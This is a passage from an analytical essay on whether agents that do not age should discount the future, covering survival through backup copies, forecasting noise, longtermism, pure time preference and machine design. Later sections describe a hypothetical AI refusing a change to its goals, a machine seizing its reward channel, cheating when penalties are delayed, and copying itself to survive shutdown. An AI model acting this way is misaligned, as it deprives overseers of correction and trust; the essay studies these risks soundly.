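Let p(t) = μ^N(t) be the chance of losing every copy in period t, when the agent has N(t) copies. The chance of surviving for ever is

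P = (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × (1 − p(3)) × …

As long as there is always at least one copy, p(t) is at most μ, so −ln(1 − p(t)) lies between p(t) and p(t)/(1 − μ). Summing over all periods shows that −ln P lies between the sum of the p(t) and that sum divided by 1 − μ. So P is above zero exactly when the sum of the p(t) is finite.

Now let the number of copies be 1 + log_a(t) for some number a greater than 1. This schedule adds one copy each time the agent's age is multiplied by a. Then

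p(t) = μ·μ^(log_a t) = μ·t^(−b), where b = ln(1/μ)/ln a

The sum of t^(−b) over all whole numbers t is finite if b is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. The condition b > 1 is the same as a < 1/μ. Logarithmic growth therefore gives the agent a positive chance of surviving for ever, provided that it adds copies often enough. Rounding the number of copies up to a whole number only lowers the risk. (Sandberg and Armstrong leave out the initial 1. Read literally, their schedule starts with no copies at all, but this does not affect the rest of the proof.)

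If μ is 1% a year, a must be less than 100. Suppose the agent takes a = 10 and keeps two copies for the first nine years, three from year 10 to year 99, four from year 100 to year 999, and one more whenever the number of the year gains a digit. The total risk in the first stage is 9 in 10,000. Each later stage lasts ten times as long as the one before, but its yearly risk is a hundredth as large, so its total risk is a tenth as large. The total risk over all future time is about one in a thousand, and the agent would have only 11 copies a billion years from now.

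If the agent added a copy only after each hundredfold increase in age, the extra length of each stage would exactly cancel the extra safety. The agent would have about a 99% chance of surviving each stage, but no chance of surviving all of them, because the stages never end. There is no slowest schedule that works, because any working schedule would still work if the agent waited one more period before adding one of the copies.

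On the tenfold schedule, the agent's discount function starts at 1, falls to about 0.999 and stays there, so accidents of this kind give the agent practically no reason to discount. Because the function never approaches zero, a steady flow of utility has an infinite expected total, and the go player's problem with endless lessons returns.

### Two corrections to the copying argument

Sandberg and Armstrong also ask how fast the agent must make copies to keep up with its losses. They multiply the current number of copies by μ and by a copying rate R, and require the result to equal the number needed next period. For a schedule of log_a(n) copies in period n, this gives

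R = log_a(n+1)/(μ·log_a(n))

which falls towards 1/μ. But μ is the share of copies that accidents *destroy*. The copies that remain to do the copying are a share 1 − μ, so the correct formula is

R = log_a(n+1)/((1 − μ)·log_a(n))

which falls towards 1/(1 − μ). With μ at 1%, their formula would have the agent multiply its copies a hundredfold in every period. The corrected one requires it to turn every 100 survivors into about 101. Their conclusion that the necessary rate is bounded still holds, and for small risks the task is much easier than they suggest. These are averages, of course. After a very bad year, a single survivor may have to rebuild the whole collection.

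The other correction concerns a world that is getting safer. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a risk to each copy that falls over time as k·t^(−α), and conclude that the number of copies must still grow if α is below 1. That is too pessimistic if the survivors replace missing copies every period. With a constant number N, the chance of losing them all in period t is

(k·t^(−α))^N = k^N·t^(−αN)

The sum of these chances is finite whenever αN is greater than 1. Any fixed number of copies above 1/α therefore gives the agent a chance of surviving for ever, provided that k is below 1 so that the first period is survivable. If the risk falls as one over the square root of time, α is 1/2 and the agent needs at least three copies. Two are not enough because their combined risk falls only as 1/t, so the sum is infinite.

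The mistake comes from how Sandberg and Armstrong measure time. They use units that each contain the same amount of risk, then apply their result for a constant risk. As the world gets safer, each unit lasts longer in ordinary time, so applying that result assumes that the survivors wait longer and longer before they replace a lost copy. If they keep to a yearly schedule, the falling risk makes the collection safer without any extra copies. The agent has to keep adding copies only if the risk does not fall (α = 0).

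### Dangers that copies share

All of this assumes that the copies' fates are independent, which is hard to arrange. Suppose a proportion r of M copies always survive or perish together, while the rest are independent. The linked copies then count as only one, so the chance of losing everything is μ^(1 + (1 − r)M). If three of six copies are in the same building and share the same fate, the agent is as safe as it would be with four independent copies.

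Partial links like this one raise the number of copies needed, but the scheme still works. Even if the agent had to square the number to get the same protection, it would need only 121 copies a billion years from now on the tenfold schedule. Sandberg and Armstrong note that a large collection of backups can also create danger by becoming a target for terrorists.

A *common-mode hazard* is a danger that destroys all copies of an agent at once. If it has probability c in each period, the total hazard is approximately c + μ^N, so adding copies cannot reduce it below c. The next table assumes that each copy has a 1% yearly risk of its own and uses an illustrative common-mode hazard of one in 100,000 a year.

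| Copies | Yearly chance of losing all to separate accidents | Total yearly hazard | Average lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.001% | 100 years |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.011% | 9,100 years |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 0.0011% | 91,000 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.001001% | 99,900 years |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001% | 100,000 years |

The second and third copies are extremely valuable, the fourth adds a little, and the fifth adds almost nothing. After that, the agent's discount rate is the rate of common-mode hazards, which destroy every copy at once. Sandberg and Armstrong expect these hazards to dominate in practice, and they accept that the agent cannot survive for ever unless the hazard rate diminishes towards zero. Even a diminishing rate can make eventual destruction certain, as it does when the rate is 1/t in year t, because the yearly chances still add up to infinity.

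Whether a danger is common-mode depends on where the copies are. A fire can destroy every copy in a building, and a flood can destroy every copy in a city. If each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being destroyed in a given year, a hundred copies at one site have at least that chance of all being lost. With copies at two independent sites, the chance of losing both sites in the same year is about one in a million. Spreading copies around the Earth protects against local disasters, but a large enough asteroid impact could destroy every site. To reduce that danger by copying, the agent would need a copy off the Earth.

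Keeping copies far apart does not protect them from every hazard they share. Identical copies have identical flaws, so an input that makes one erase itself will do the same to any other that receives it. A company that retires a model can switch off every instance it runs, wherever they are. The repair system can also fail, by overlooking a lost copy or by replacing a good copy with a damaged one. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest using several independent repair systems, each able to replace the others, and adding more over time. They admit that this reduces only the dangers that come from the scheme itself.

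Physics ultimately limits how far copying can protect the agent. Nothing travels faster than light, so the agent's copies can occupy at most a sphere whose radius grows at light speed, and their number can grow no faster than the cube of time. Cubic growth is far faster than a logarithmic schedule requires. But the expansion of the universe will eventually put new material out of reach, and matter may not remain stable enough to store information. Sandberg and Armstrong call this "the ultimate common-mode risk."

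### Whether a restored copy is the same agent

Copying lowers the agent's hazard rate only if the restored copy counts as the agent. This hardly matters for the machine that looks after a forest, because a copy with the same goals and abilities will prune the oak just as well. The machine can therefore plan as if it will be there itself. The only loss is what it learned after its last backup.

The go player's utility comes from games he plays himself, so his goals must specify whether a restored copy's wins count as his own. Suppose he is a program with one running copy and two in storage, each with an independent 1% risk of destruction per year. If a restored copy's wins count fully, his effective risk is one in a million per year, and by the earlier calculation he should take 1,253 weeks of lessons. If they count for nothing, his risk is still 1% and he should stop after 338 weeks.

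He might take an intermediate view and regard a restored copy as nine-tenths a continuation of himself, so that each restoration reduces the weight of all later wins by a tenth. With one restoration expected every hundred years, he would discount by about 0.1% a year and take 566 weeks of lessons. Lowering that rate would require preventing the accidents that make restoration necessary, or giving him different goals, rather than storing more copies.

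## Limits on foresight and influence

An agent that is certain to live forever could still be unable to plan for the distant future or change it. Tyler counted both limits among the causes of discounting.

### Shallow search in chess

Tyler illustrated limited foresight with computer chess. A program chooses a move by trying sequences of moves and replies. It can't follow them all to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the position with an evaluation function, a quick formula that may, for instance, count pieces. Suppose a program looks four turns ahead, counting both players' turns, and giving up its queen now would force checkmate on the seventh. The program finds the loss of the queen but not the checkmate, so it rejects the move. Weak programs also take pieces offered as bait. They behave as though they valued short-term gain over winning.

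Looking further ahead takes much more computation. With about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, there are about 810,000 sequences of four turns, and each extra turn multiplies the number by 30. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore search only about two turns deeper in the same time. Programs can search deeper by discarding unpromising sequences early, but depth still grows slowly with computing power.

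Perplexed replied that chess has no discounting, because a win on move 50 is worth as much as a win on move 5. He added that an evaluation function should estimate the result of the whole game, not the gains up to the point where the search stops. He argued that people who judged school only by how much they enjoyed it before graduation would never go. If he ran short of computing power, he said, he would make a rougher estimate of the whole future instead of ignoring part of it. Tyler answered that a limited agent can't make good estimates of the whole future.

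Perplexed was right that not looking ahead differs from not caring, and we can tell them apart by adding the winning sequence to the program's search. The program will then give up its queen, whereas an agent that put almost no weight on the seventh turn would keep the queen despite knowing about the checkmate.

An agent can also have a good reason to leave distant problems for later. Perplexed argued that someone in 2007 should be more concerned about a family's water supply in 2008 than about another family's in 2009, because she will have another year to work on the second problem. Tyler classed this as instrumental discounting. The argument applies especially well to an agent that does not age, because it can expect to be there in 2099 to deal with most of the problems of 2100, whereas a person has to act now or rely on others. Such an agent might spend very little thought on the next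 century even if it cares about that century as much as this one.

### How noisy forecasts imitate discounting

Even the kind of estimate that Perplexed wanted can make a patient agent look impatient. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, consider an agent that values all times equally and simulates future events to find out how good they will be. Each simulation gives an estimate s of an event's true utility u. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the delay. The agent also knows that events of this type have an average utility of μ, with variance σ². If the noise has variance v(t) for an event t years away, the agent's best guess is

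μ + F(t)(s − μ), where F(t) = 1/(1 + v(t)/σ²)

The agent should rely more on the average when the simulation is noisier. If the average is zero, it will typically value the event at F(t)u, as if it were discounting. If the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay, F(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the variance added each year divided by σ². When α is 0.1, an event ten years away gets a weight of one-half, and an event a century away gets one-eleventh.

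Perplexed doubted that uncertainty about the future would produce an exponential discount curve, and this curve is not exponential. Its discount rate starts at 10% a year and falls to about 0.9% after a century. The curve would be exponential only if the variance also grew exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption.

They give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Hitting a pothole usually reduces her utility by 1 unit, but hitting this one would reduce it by 4, and steering around it would reduce it by 2. The loss varies among potholes with a variance of 1, and the noise in her estimate of this one has a variance of 9. On average she will therefore expect to lose only 1.3 units by hitting it, so she doesn't steer around it. She cares about the jolt as much as anyone would, but she can't see clearly how deep the hole is from that distance.

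This differs from real discounting because the agent's estimates move towards the average, which need not be zero. If visits to a certain city are usually worth 1 unit, a visit that will be worth only half a unit looks better from a distance than it will be. The agent may also change its mind as an event approaches, as an impatient person does, but only because it has learned something. Its preferences are still time-consistent, so it has no reason to give anything up to bind itself to its earlier plan.

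Computing power can remove much of this effect. Averaging n independent simulations divides the variance of the noise by n. With a hundred simulations, α falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and the weight on an event a century away rises from 0.09 to 0.91. Gabaix and Laibson cite studies in which people with higher IQ scores discounted less. They also describe monkeys that seemed to discount by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but very little in a similar task that resembled foraging.

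More simulations do not help if they all share the same mistake. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially, so even much better measurements extend the forecast only slightly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately gains about 20 days. No amount of computing can predict a truly random event. Other agents' choices are hard to predict partly because they respond to what the agent does, and those agents may also be getting faster computers.

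This remaining unpredictability is not in itself a reason to discount. A coin toss that will give the go player either 2 units or nothing is worth 1 unit on average, whether it happens this afternoon or in fifty years.

### The go player's strokes and breakthroughs

Perplexed wanted to see the mathematics behind the claim that an uncertain future acts like discounting, so he proposed a test case. Twice a year, the go player has a small stroke that turns 5% of his wins into losses, and once a year he has a breakthrough that turns 10% of his losses into wins. Perplexed suspected that this uncertainty would not justify discounting, but he had not done the calculation.

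Leave death aside, and let w be the share of games that the player wins. A stroke changes w to 0.95w, and a breakthrough changes it to 0.9w + 0.1. Now compare him with a twin who has taken one more lesson and wins a share w + d. After a stroke the gap between them is 0.95d. After a breakthrough it is 0.9 times what it was, because the twin has fewer losses left to turn into wins. So a year later the gap is

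0.95² × 0.9 × d ≈ 0.81d

The order of the events makes no difference. Breakthroughs help both players, yet they make the extra lesson less valuable.

With the same hours and fees as before, the player's first lesson costs 74 units and initially earns him an extra 0.96 units a week, or about 50 a year. This benefit shrinks by about 19% a year, a continuous rate of 0.208. Even though he never dies and discounts nothing, the benefit adds up to a finite total of about 50/0.208, or 240 units.

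The first lesson is still worth taking, but he no longer has a reason to study forever without playing. If he can take only one unbroken course of lessons, he should stop after a little over 100 weeks, when he wins about 80% of his games. If lessons are always available, he will earn the most per week in the long run by spending between a fifth and a quarter of his weeks on them.

The lesson's benefit fades because each stroke or breakthrough brings stronger and weaker players closer together. Uncertainty has almost nothing to do with it. The figure of 0.81 is based on these events coming on schedule. If they came at random with the same average frequency, the expected gap after a year would be 0.82d. If chance instead raised or lowered his skill by the same amount however good he was, his skill would become harder and harder to predict. But a lesson that raised it by one step would still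 leave it one step higher, on average, at every later date. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, makes the same point about a society whose moral values drift at random.

So Perplexed's intuition was right about utility but wrong about lessons. A win in year ten still counts as one unit, and the strokes do not reduce the value of a one-unit prize that an admirer promises the player in ten years. But the benefit of today's lesson will have shrunk to an eighth by then. A surprise opening might lose its advantage within a month, as his regular opponents learn how to answer it. Because the rate of fading depends on the act, no single discount function can represent it.

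The effects of some acts do not fade in this way. If someone pulls the player out of the path of a car, every game he plays afterwards depends on that rescue, however many strokes or breakthroughs he has. The expected benefit of the rescue falls over time only as fast as his chance of having survived other dangers.

An agent gains little from a longer life if the effects of its acts fade quickly. If the player also has a 5% yearly chance of death, this adds to the rate of strokes and breakthroughs, and his first lesson is worth about 193 units. Removing only death raises this value to 240, while removing only the strokes and breakthroughs raises it to 973.

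### Whether effects wash out

Philosophers have asked how far the effects of ordinary acts fade with time. The answer matters for longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with how the distant future goes. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a strong form of this view in *The case for strong longtermism*. They consider an objection they call the washing-out hypothesis, which holds that the expected difference between two acts shrinks with time, fast enough that their near-term effects usually matter most. They agree that this is true of some decisions.

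The hypothesis is about the effects an agent can *expect*, since the actual effects may be enormous. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad 2021) gives the example of a driver who might crash into the future founder of a world government or the founder's chief opponent. Either crash could change history, but the driver has no reason to think one more likely than the other, so their expected effects largely cancel out.

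Other effects do fade. Thorstad reports that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. By contrast, Rome's destruction of Carthage has affected the world ever since, but it is still hard to say whether for better or worse. Better foresight would help someone facing a decision like Rome's, but it would not make the economic effects of a bombing last longer.

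There are exceptions. Evidence suggests that the slave trade has lowered trust in the worst-affected regions to this day, though Thorstad notes that many such findings are controversial. The evidence on forecasting is also limited. In research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts' accuracy fell towards chance within about five years, although Tarsney points out that it stayed significantly above chance. He knows of no collection of forecasts extending more than a century ahead, so nobody can measure how well people predict over such periods.

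Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) notes that people who think most effects fade over time often make an exception for human extinction. Greaves and MacAskill explain this exception with the idea of a persistent state, one the world tends to stay in for a very long time once it gets there. Humanity's existence and its extinction are both persistent states, so an act that makes extinction less likely, such as searching for asteroids on a collision course with Earth, can have lasting expected effects. Thorstad is sceptical about many other supposed long-term benefits but accepts those of asteroid searches, partly because astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction.

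Even the benefit of preventing extinction can fade. Tarsney's model includes events much like the go player's strokes and breakthroughs. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilization that an earlier effort saved, or a new civilization might have arisen by then even if the old one had died out. After either event, the earlier effort no longer makes a difference. If such events occur at a constant rate r, the chance that the effort still matters after t years is exp(−rt).

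Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing pandemics with spending it on public health in poor countries. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, if humanity eventually settles other star systems, preventing pandemics does more expected good as long as r is below about 0.000135 a year. At that rate, the effort matters for about 7,400 years on average. If humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, r must be below about 0.000000012, or an average of 83 million years. Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism, and less cautious ones raise the second threshold to about 0.006, or 170 years.

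Agents that do not age might make some effects last longer. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists the first immortal beings among the developments that could do so. *AGI and lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve a set of goals exactly, and to build institutions that pursue them competently for millions of years. These institutions could correct for disturbances they had not foreseen, as a thermostat does when someone opens a window.

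However, an agent that keeps correcting its course also undoes the effects of many of its earlier acts. If the machine that looks after a forest plants some young oaks in the wrong place and moves them the following spring, the oaks lose about a year's growth. But if the machine adopts the wrong goal, it may go on correcting the forest towards that goal for as long as it exists.

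## Whether to prefer the present for its own sake

Suppose an agent knows that it will survive, that its abilities will not decline, and what each of its actions will lead to. It then has no instrumental reason to discount the future. If it still gives less weight to later utility, it has a pure time preference, which most philosophers think nothing could justify.

### Arguments for counting all times equally

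Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, held that the time at which people live can't affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. He applied the same principle within a single life, where a good is not worth less because it comes later. This second version applies to the go player, who has only his own wins to consider. Frank Ramsey, a mathematician who also worked on the economics of saving, wrote in 1928 that pure time preference was "ethically indefensible" and came from weakness of the imagination. He had discounted the future himself in a talk a few years earlier, when he said that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this, at compound discount, was almost nothing.

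Derek Parfit thought we should treat distance in time the same way as distance in space. Nobody thinks that a harm matters some fixed percentage less for every yard between the person who causes it and the victim. Distance often goes along with things that do matter, such as knowing less about what the victim needs, but we should take account of those things directly.

Yudkowsky compared discrimination by date to racial discrimination. He added that discrimination always seems easier to justify when you are not the victim, but that you will later be a victim of discrimination by date. This applies especially to an agent that does not age, because it will live through the years it now neglects.

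He also worked out what a 5% rate implies. It would justify saving one person from torture today even if, as a result, 168 people were tortured a century later, or a googol people (a one followed by a hundred zeros) were tortured 4,490 years later. A lower rate justifies the same trades over longer delays. At 0.1% a year, saving one person today would outweigh the torture of 168 people about 5,100 years later.

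### Giordano Bruno and the time machine

A discount rate that gives later people less weight should also give earlier people more. The Inquisition burned the philosopher Giordano Bruno in 1600, 408 years before Yudkowsky's essay. Extending a 5% annual discount backwards gives Bruno 1/0.95⁴⁰⁸, or about 1.2 billion, times the weight of a person in 2008. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who would not burn that many people today to save Bruno does not really have a pure time preference of 5% a year.

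Someone who discounts can answer that the calculation applies the discount function to the past, where it has no use. Perplexed said that no decision he made in 2014 could affect events in 2012, so it didn't matter what weight he gave them. An agent could also give less weight to events the further they are from the present, whether past or future, in which case Bruno would count for less than a billionth of a person alive today. Some of our behaviour fits this. A commenter under the essay pointed out that we could do more of what our ancestors wanted, such as remembering and revering them, but mostly don't bother.

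This symmetrical discounting is also odd. On Monday, such an agent wants its treat on Wednesday rather than Thursday. On Friday, it wishes the treat had come on Thursday, because Thursday is now closer. It can't act on the wish, so the wish is harmless. But the agent now favours times near the present rather than earlier times.

Yudkowsky got his interest in the past from Carl Shulman, who argued that a machine with a 5% discount rate would have an almost unlimited incentive to look for a way to travel back in time. A unit of utility a thousand years ago would count about 1.9 × 10²² times as much as one today. Even a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of delivering it would be worth about 19,000 units today, so the machine might use all its resources to search for wormholes.

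Two replies from commenters weaken this as an argument against discounting specifically. An agent that does not discount could have a similar incentive to spend everything on escaping the eventual death of the universe, because it would also place enormous value on a tiny chance of an endless future. And if resources grow when invested, even an agent that values all times equally would gain a lot by sending some back to an earlier date. The problem seems to come from letting an agent multiply tiny probabilities by unlimited stakes. The designers of Shulman's machine can easily fix it, though, by giving past events a weight of no more than 1.

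The thousand-year planning limit is harder to repair. One commenter defended it by saying that a machine that serves human wishes would not let the galaxy explode in year 1,001, because the people alive in year 1,000 would not want to live in one that was about to explode. This works only if those people know about the danger and care about what follows. If the machine could keep the explosion secret, it would have no reason to prevent the explosion. The defence also relies on people who look further ahead than the machine does, so it gives no reason to build a machine with the limit.

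### What people choose, and what they may choose

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that our behaviour shows how little we care about the far future. A hundred dollars invested at 5% grows to about $13,150 in a century. If people cared about their successors as much as themselves, and believed the money would reach them, presumably many more people would leave money invested for that long.

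The evidence that people care little about the distant future is weaker than it looks. People may choose not to leave money in a fund because they doubt it will last a hundred years, or because they expect its recipients to be much richer than they are. Tyler pointed out that people often invest in their descendants by investing in their children, who can manage the family's resources better than their parents could when infirm or dead. Even if Hanson is right about what people care about, his argument does not show that they are right to care so little, and it applies to a machine only if its designers want it to share human attitudes.

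A bolder defence says that goals need no justification, and Tyler himself accepted that agents can have any goals they like, including ones that discount. Many economists take a similar view. According to Rizzo and Whitman, in *Present Bias and Time Preference*, Bryan Caplan is in a small minority of economists who think all discounting of utility is irrational. Other economists consider discount rates irrational when they conflict with one another, not when they are merely above zero. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* derives discounting at a constant rate from a form of neutrality about time, which shows how far this kind of consistency is from Sidgwick's position.

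If preferring the present is a matter of taste, like preferring vanilla to chocolate, then an agent that already discounts the future is not irrational for doing so. But this defence does not help a designer choose an agent's goals, because it permits a discount rate of zero as well as one of 5%.

Rizzo and Whitman offer a more substantial reason to care less about one's own future. A person's distant future self may have different preferences and values, and so may be partly someone else. Caring less about that future self would then be no more irrational than caring less about a stranger.

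An agent that does not age could still have a reason to discount the future if what it cares about changes. A go player who lives for 10,000 years may come to find go boring, and he might now care little about the pleasure his later self will take in gardening. This gives him a reason to discount for how much he will change, not for how much time will pass. If he changes quickly in his first century and hardly at all afterwards, his discount rate should fall almost to zero after that century. Unlike a person, who can't stop changing, a machine that can preserve its goals exactly has very little reason of this kind to discount.

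### Duties to the next generation

One LessWrong post tried to justify discounting other people's welfare by dividing responsibility among generations. Its writer felt responsible mainly for the people around him, and about 30% less for each successive generation. He would do his duty to the next generation and expect it to do the same for its successors, whose problems it could foresee better than he could. If he spread his concern over too many generations, the next one would not get its fair share.

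If generations are 25 years apart, this is a discount rate of about 1.4% a year. After ten generations a person's weight is 0.028, so about 35 people count as much as one person today. A commenter observed that there may well be more than 35 times as many people by then.

The argument supports dividing the work among generations more than dividing the concern. Parents usually know better than great-grandparents what a child needs, so great-grandparents should often leave the decisions to them. But some problems cannot wait. If engineers bury radioactive waste in a container that will leak in 250 years, the cheapest time to make a better container is before they bury it. The nine generations in between are no reason for the engineers to give less weight to the people who will live near the leak.

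An agent that does not age has no next generation to leave its planning to, but it can leave some of it to its later self. Being able to put off planning is no reason to care less about the outcome.

### Partiality towards kin

Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, develops a better version of the argument. Economists use δ for the rate of pure time preference, and its value has large practical effects. In the dispute over how much to spend on preventing climate change, William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5% a year. Nicholas Stern rejected pure time preference and set δ at 0.1%, only to allow for the risk of human extinction. Relative to a unit of utility today, a unit a century from now has a weight of about 0.22 at Nordhaus's rate and 0.90 at Stern's.

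Philosophers often object to a positive δ because being born later doesn't make people less deserving or their needs less urgent. Mogensen thinks this objection misses *agent-relative* reasons, which depend on a person's relationship to others. For instance, he cares more about his wife than about anyone else because of his relationship to her, but he does not think that other people have a lower moral status or that everyone should care most about her. Most people think we may favour our children in this way, and our grandchildren to a lesser degree. If this partiality weakens with each generation, people may give each generation's welfare less weight than the previous generation's.

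Parfit objected that such ties could not justify discounting grave harms and would require a discount rate that declines over time. Mogensen replies to the first objection that relationships seem to matter even to the morality of harm. Someone who may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one seems to have a stronger reason not to if the one is their own child.

An example shows why the rate would decline. Suppose a parent gives a stranger's welfare a weight of 1 and their child's a weight of 10, and the extra 9 halves with each further generation. A grandchild then gets 5.5 and a great-grandchild 3.25, falls of 45% and 41%. Between the tenth generation and the eleventh, the weight falls by less than 1%, because those descendants already count for hardly more than strangers. They never count for less than strangers, so the function levels off at 1 rather than zero.

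The argument also covers only some of the people alive at any time. A stranger born next year is no more closely related to me than one born in 2200. Mogensen accepts this limit for individual choices, but argues that it largely disappears when humanity decides as a whole, as with climate policy, because the next generation then consists of the decision-makers' children.

A machine has no children. Even if its copies count as relatives, its ties to them need not weaken with time, because an exact copy that starts running in a thousand years is as similar to it as one that starts tomorrow. If living people appoint the machine to manage a fund for them, it might have to favour their children over their remote descendants, as a human trustee would. But that partiality would belong to its clients, and the machine would have no reason to apply it to its own games of go.

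### Robust Temporalism

In all of these arguments, time stands in for something else, such as kinship or changes in personality. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the view that closeness in time matters in itself. On this view, which he calls Robust Temporalism, some duties, including the duty to save lives, are always stronger towards people who are closer to us in time.

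Lloyd's main example is a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker with two missile launchers. One missile will kill all 5,000 inhabitants of a town in five days, and the other will kill all 6,000 inhabitants of another town in 70 years. She can deactivate only one. Many people he has asked think she should save the 5,000.

Critics often cite a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick against such views. In it, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution 100 years from now was as bad as one next year. Lloyd replies that this concerns how bad the deaths are, not whom we have a duty to save, and that a person can have a duty to do something that does not lead to the best outcome. He also finds evidence for discounting elsewhere in the survey. The median answer was that a programme would have to save 324 lives 100 years from now to be as good as one that saved 100 this year.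 54% also preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the second programme saves ten more.

We can work out the discount rate at which the two options in each choice would be equally good.

| Options | Weight that makes them equal | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lives now, or 6,000 in 70 years | 0.83 | 0.26% |
| 100 now and 50 in 25 years, or 55 now and 105 in 25 years | 0.82 | 0.80% |
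| 100 this year, or 324 in 100 years | 0.31 | 1.2% |

The bunker case therefore needs very little discounting. A one-in-six chance that the second missile will break down, or that people will have left the town by then, is enough to make the options equal. All else is supposed to be equal, but people find it hard to ignore 70 years of possible repairs and warnings. Frederick similarly worried that his respondents might have doubted that the later lives would be saved. He also thought that merely offering a choice between lives now and lives later might hint that later lives should count for less. I would not put much weight on the intuition until someone has ruled out these explanations.

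Lloyd has a better answer to another explanation, that people fail to imagine the future vividly. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed discounting of one's own future on a defective "telescopic faculty". That may be true of a young person who avoids thinking about old age, but 5,000 strangers today are no easier to picture than 6,000 very similar strangers in 70 years. Two surveys also suggest that impatience about one's own money and impatience about public policy have different causes. One found that people who were more impatient about their own money were less impatient about public policy, and the other found no correlation.

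Lloyd explains why closeness in time could matter by comparing it to family, friendship and shared nationality, which many philosophers think create special obligations. The comparison is strained, though not obviously wrong, because friends have usually done things together and come to rely on each other, while two strangers may have nothing in common except the date. Lloyd thinks discounting is plausible only if the weight given to the future levels off above zero, rather than shrinking to almost nothing as it does at 5% a year.

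Unlike the argument from kinship, Robust Temporalism would apply to a machine with no relatives. If duties weaken with the time between a choice and its effects, they do so for any agent with duties. But Robust Temporalism is a view about duties, so it gives the go player no reason to prefer a win today to a win next year. It also doesn't show that later deaths are less bad. A designer who accepted it could give a machine a utility function that counts all times equally, together with a rule about whom to save first.

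### Building a discount rate into a machine

Tyler's warning about built-in short-sightedness is plausible because a capable agent judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has. An impatient agent will usually see a patient version of itself as wasteful.

The go player shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose his designers expect him to face a 5% yearly chance of destruction, so they give him a pure time preference of 5%. Engineers then reduce his actual risk to one in a million. With his built-in rate, his best plan is still to take 183 weeks of lessons, which he values at about 80,000 units. If somebody removed that rate, he would take 1,253 weeks of lessons and start playing after 24 years. At his current 5% rate, the winnings from that longer plan are worth about 35,300 units and the fees about 36,000. He would therefore refuse the change, because it would replace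 a plan he values at 80,000 units with one that he calculates would lose about 600.

The built-in rate is also a problem before the engineers make the player safer. A competent agent will notice a 5% annual risk of destruction and allow for it. If its goals already include a 5% discount for the same risk, it counts the risk twice and discounts at about 10% a year. The player would then value his first lesson at about 490 units instead of 973.

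In a related thread, Tyler argued with a commenter who worried about threats and so wanted machines to discount human welfare at the same rate as humans do. A machine that discounted our welfare faster than we do would give little weight to our future, so it could credibly threaten to make that future horrible. A machine that discounted it more slowly could threaten to delay things we want soon. If the rates matched, carrying out either threat would be as bad by the machine's standards as by ours.

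Tyler replied that a machine that wants what people want for themselves will already respect their preferences about timing. If I would rather have a modest holiday this summer than a better one next summer, a helpful machine will book the modest one. It doesn't need to be impatient itself, because it takes my impatience into account. This answers the worry about delay quite well, but it helps less when people disagree, or when the impatience of people alive now would harm those who come later. The machine must then decide how much weight to give each person's wishes, and copying the preferences of people alive now would favour them over later generations.

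Tyler had another analogy, which I find less convincing. He imagined an ethics graduate telling the weather service to make its computer look less far ahead, because a three-month forecast was too future-oriented for a typical human. That would be silly, but a forecast doesn't determine how much the period it covers matters. A machine can predict the next century in detail and still be asked to serve someone who cares mostly about this week.

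The same commenter also suggested using discounting to keep machines under control. Designers could make a machine want something that only people can give, such as a metaphorical pat on the head, and make it discount future pats steeply. Otherwise it might put up with our displeasure now in a long plan to collect more pats later. At a discount of 10% a day, a hundred pats in 60 days are worth less than a fifth of one pat today, so the machine would not pursue such a plan.

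Tyler expected a powerful machine to take over whatever we were using to reward or punish it. Another drawback of steep discounting is that it weakens punishments as much as rewards. If people take 60 days to discover that the machine has cheated them, a penalty of a hundred pats will matter less to it, when it decides to cheat, than losing a fifth of a pat immediately. So although such a machine makes no long plans against us, it has little reason to keep its promises.

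### Testing for pure time preference

Tyler's test for pure time preference compares an agent's discounting with what its circumstances predict. If death is the only relevant circumstance, the part left over at time t is

ρ(t) = −D′(t)/D(t) − h(t)

For a machine with a discount rate of 3% a year and a hazard rate of 1%, this leaves two percentage points.

The machine acts on the risk it believes it faces, however, which may differ from the real risk. If it discounts the future only because it wrongly believes it has a 3% yearly chance of destruction, it has no pure time preference. A tester therefore has to measure its beliefs as well as its choices. Even then, any discounting that those beliefs don't explain might come from caution about its lifetime total, as in Bommier's model, rather than from a preference for the present.

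Rizzo and Whitman doubt that anyone can isolate a pure preference for the present in human beings, who always know that they may die, change their minds or enjoy things less when they are older. They even call an abstract rate of time preference a "chimera", because people compare particular pleasures at different times, never amounts of utility. Machines should be easier to test because two copies of a program, unlike two people, can be identical. A designer can tell one copy that it will be shut down next year and the other that it will run for a century, then compare their choices.

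Researchers have begun to measure the time preferences of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between money now and different amounts later. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted a hyperbola better than an exponential curve. A hyperbolic discount rate starts high and falls with delay, a pattern psychologists also find in people.

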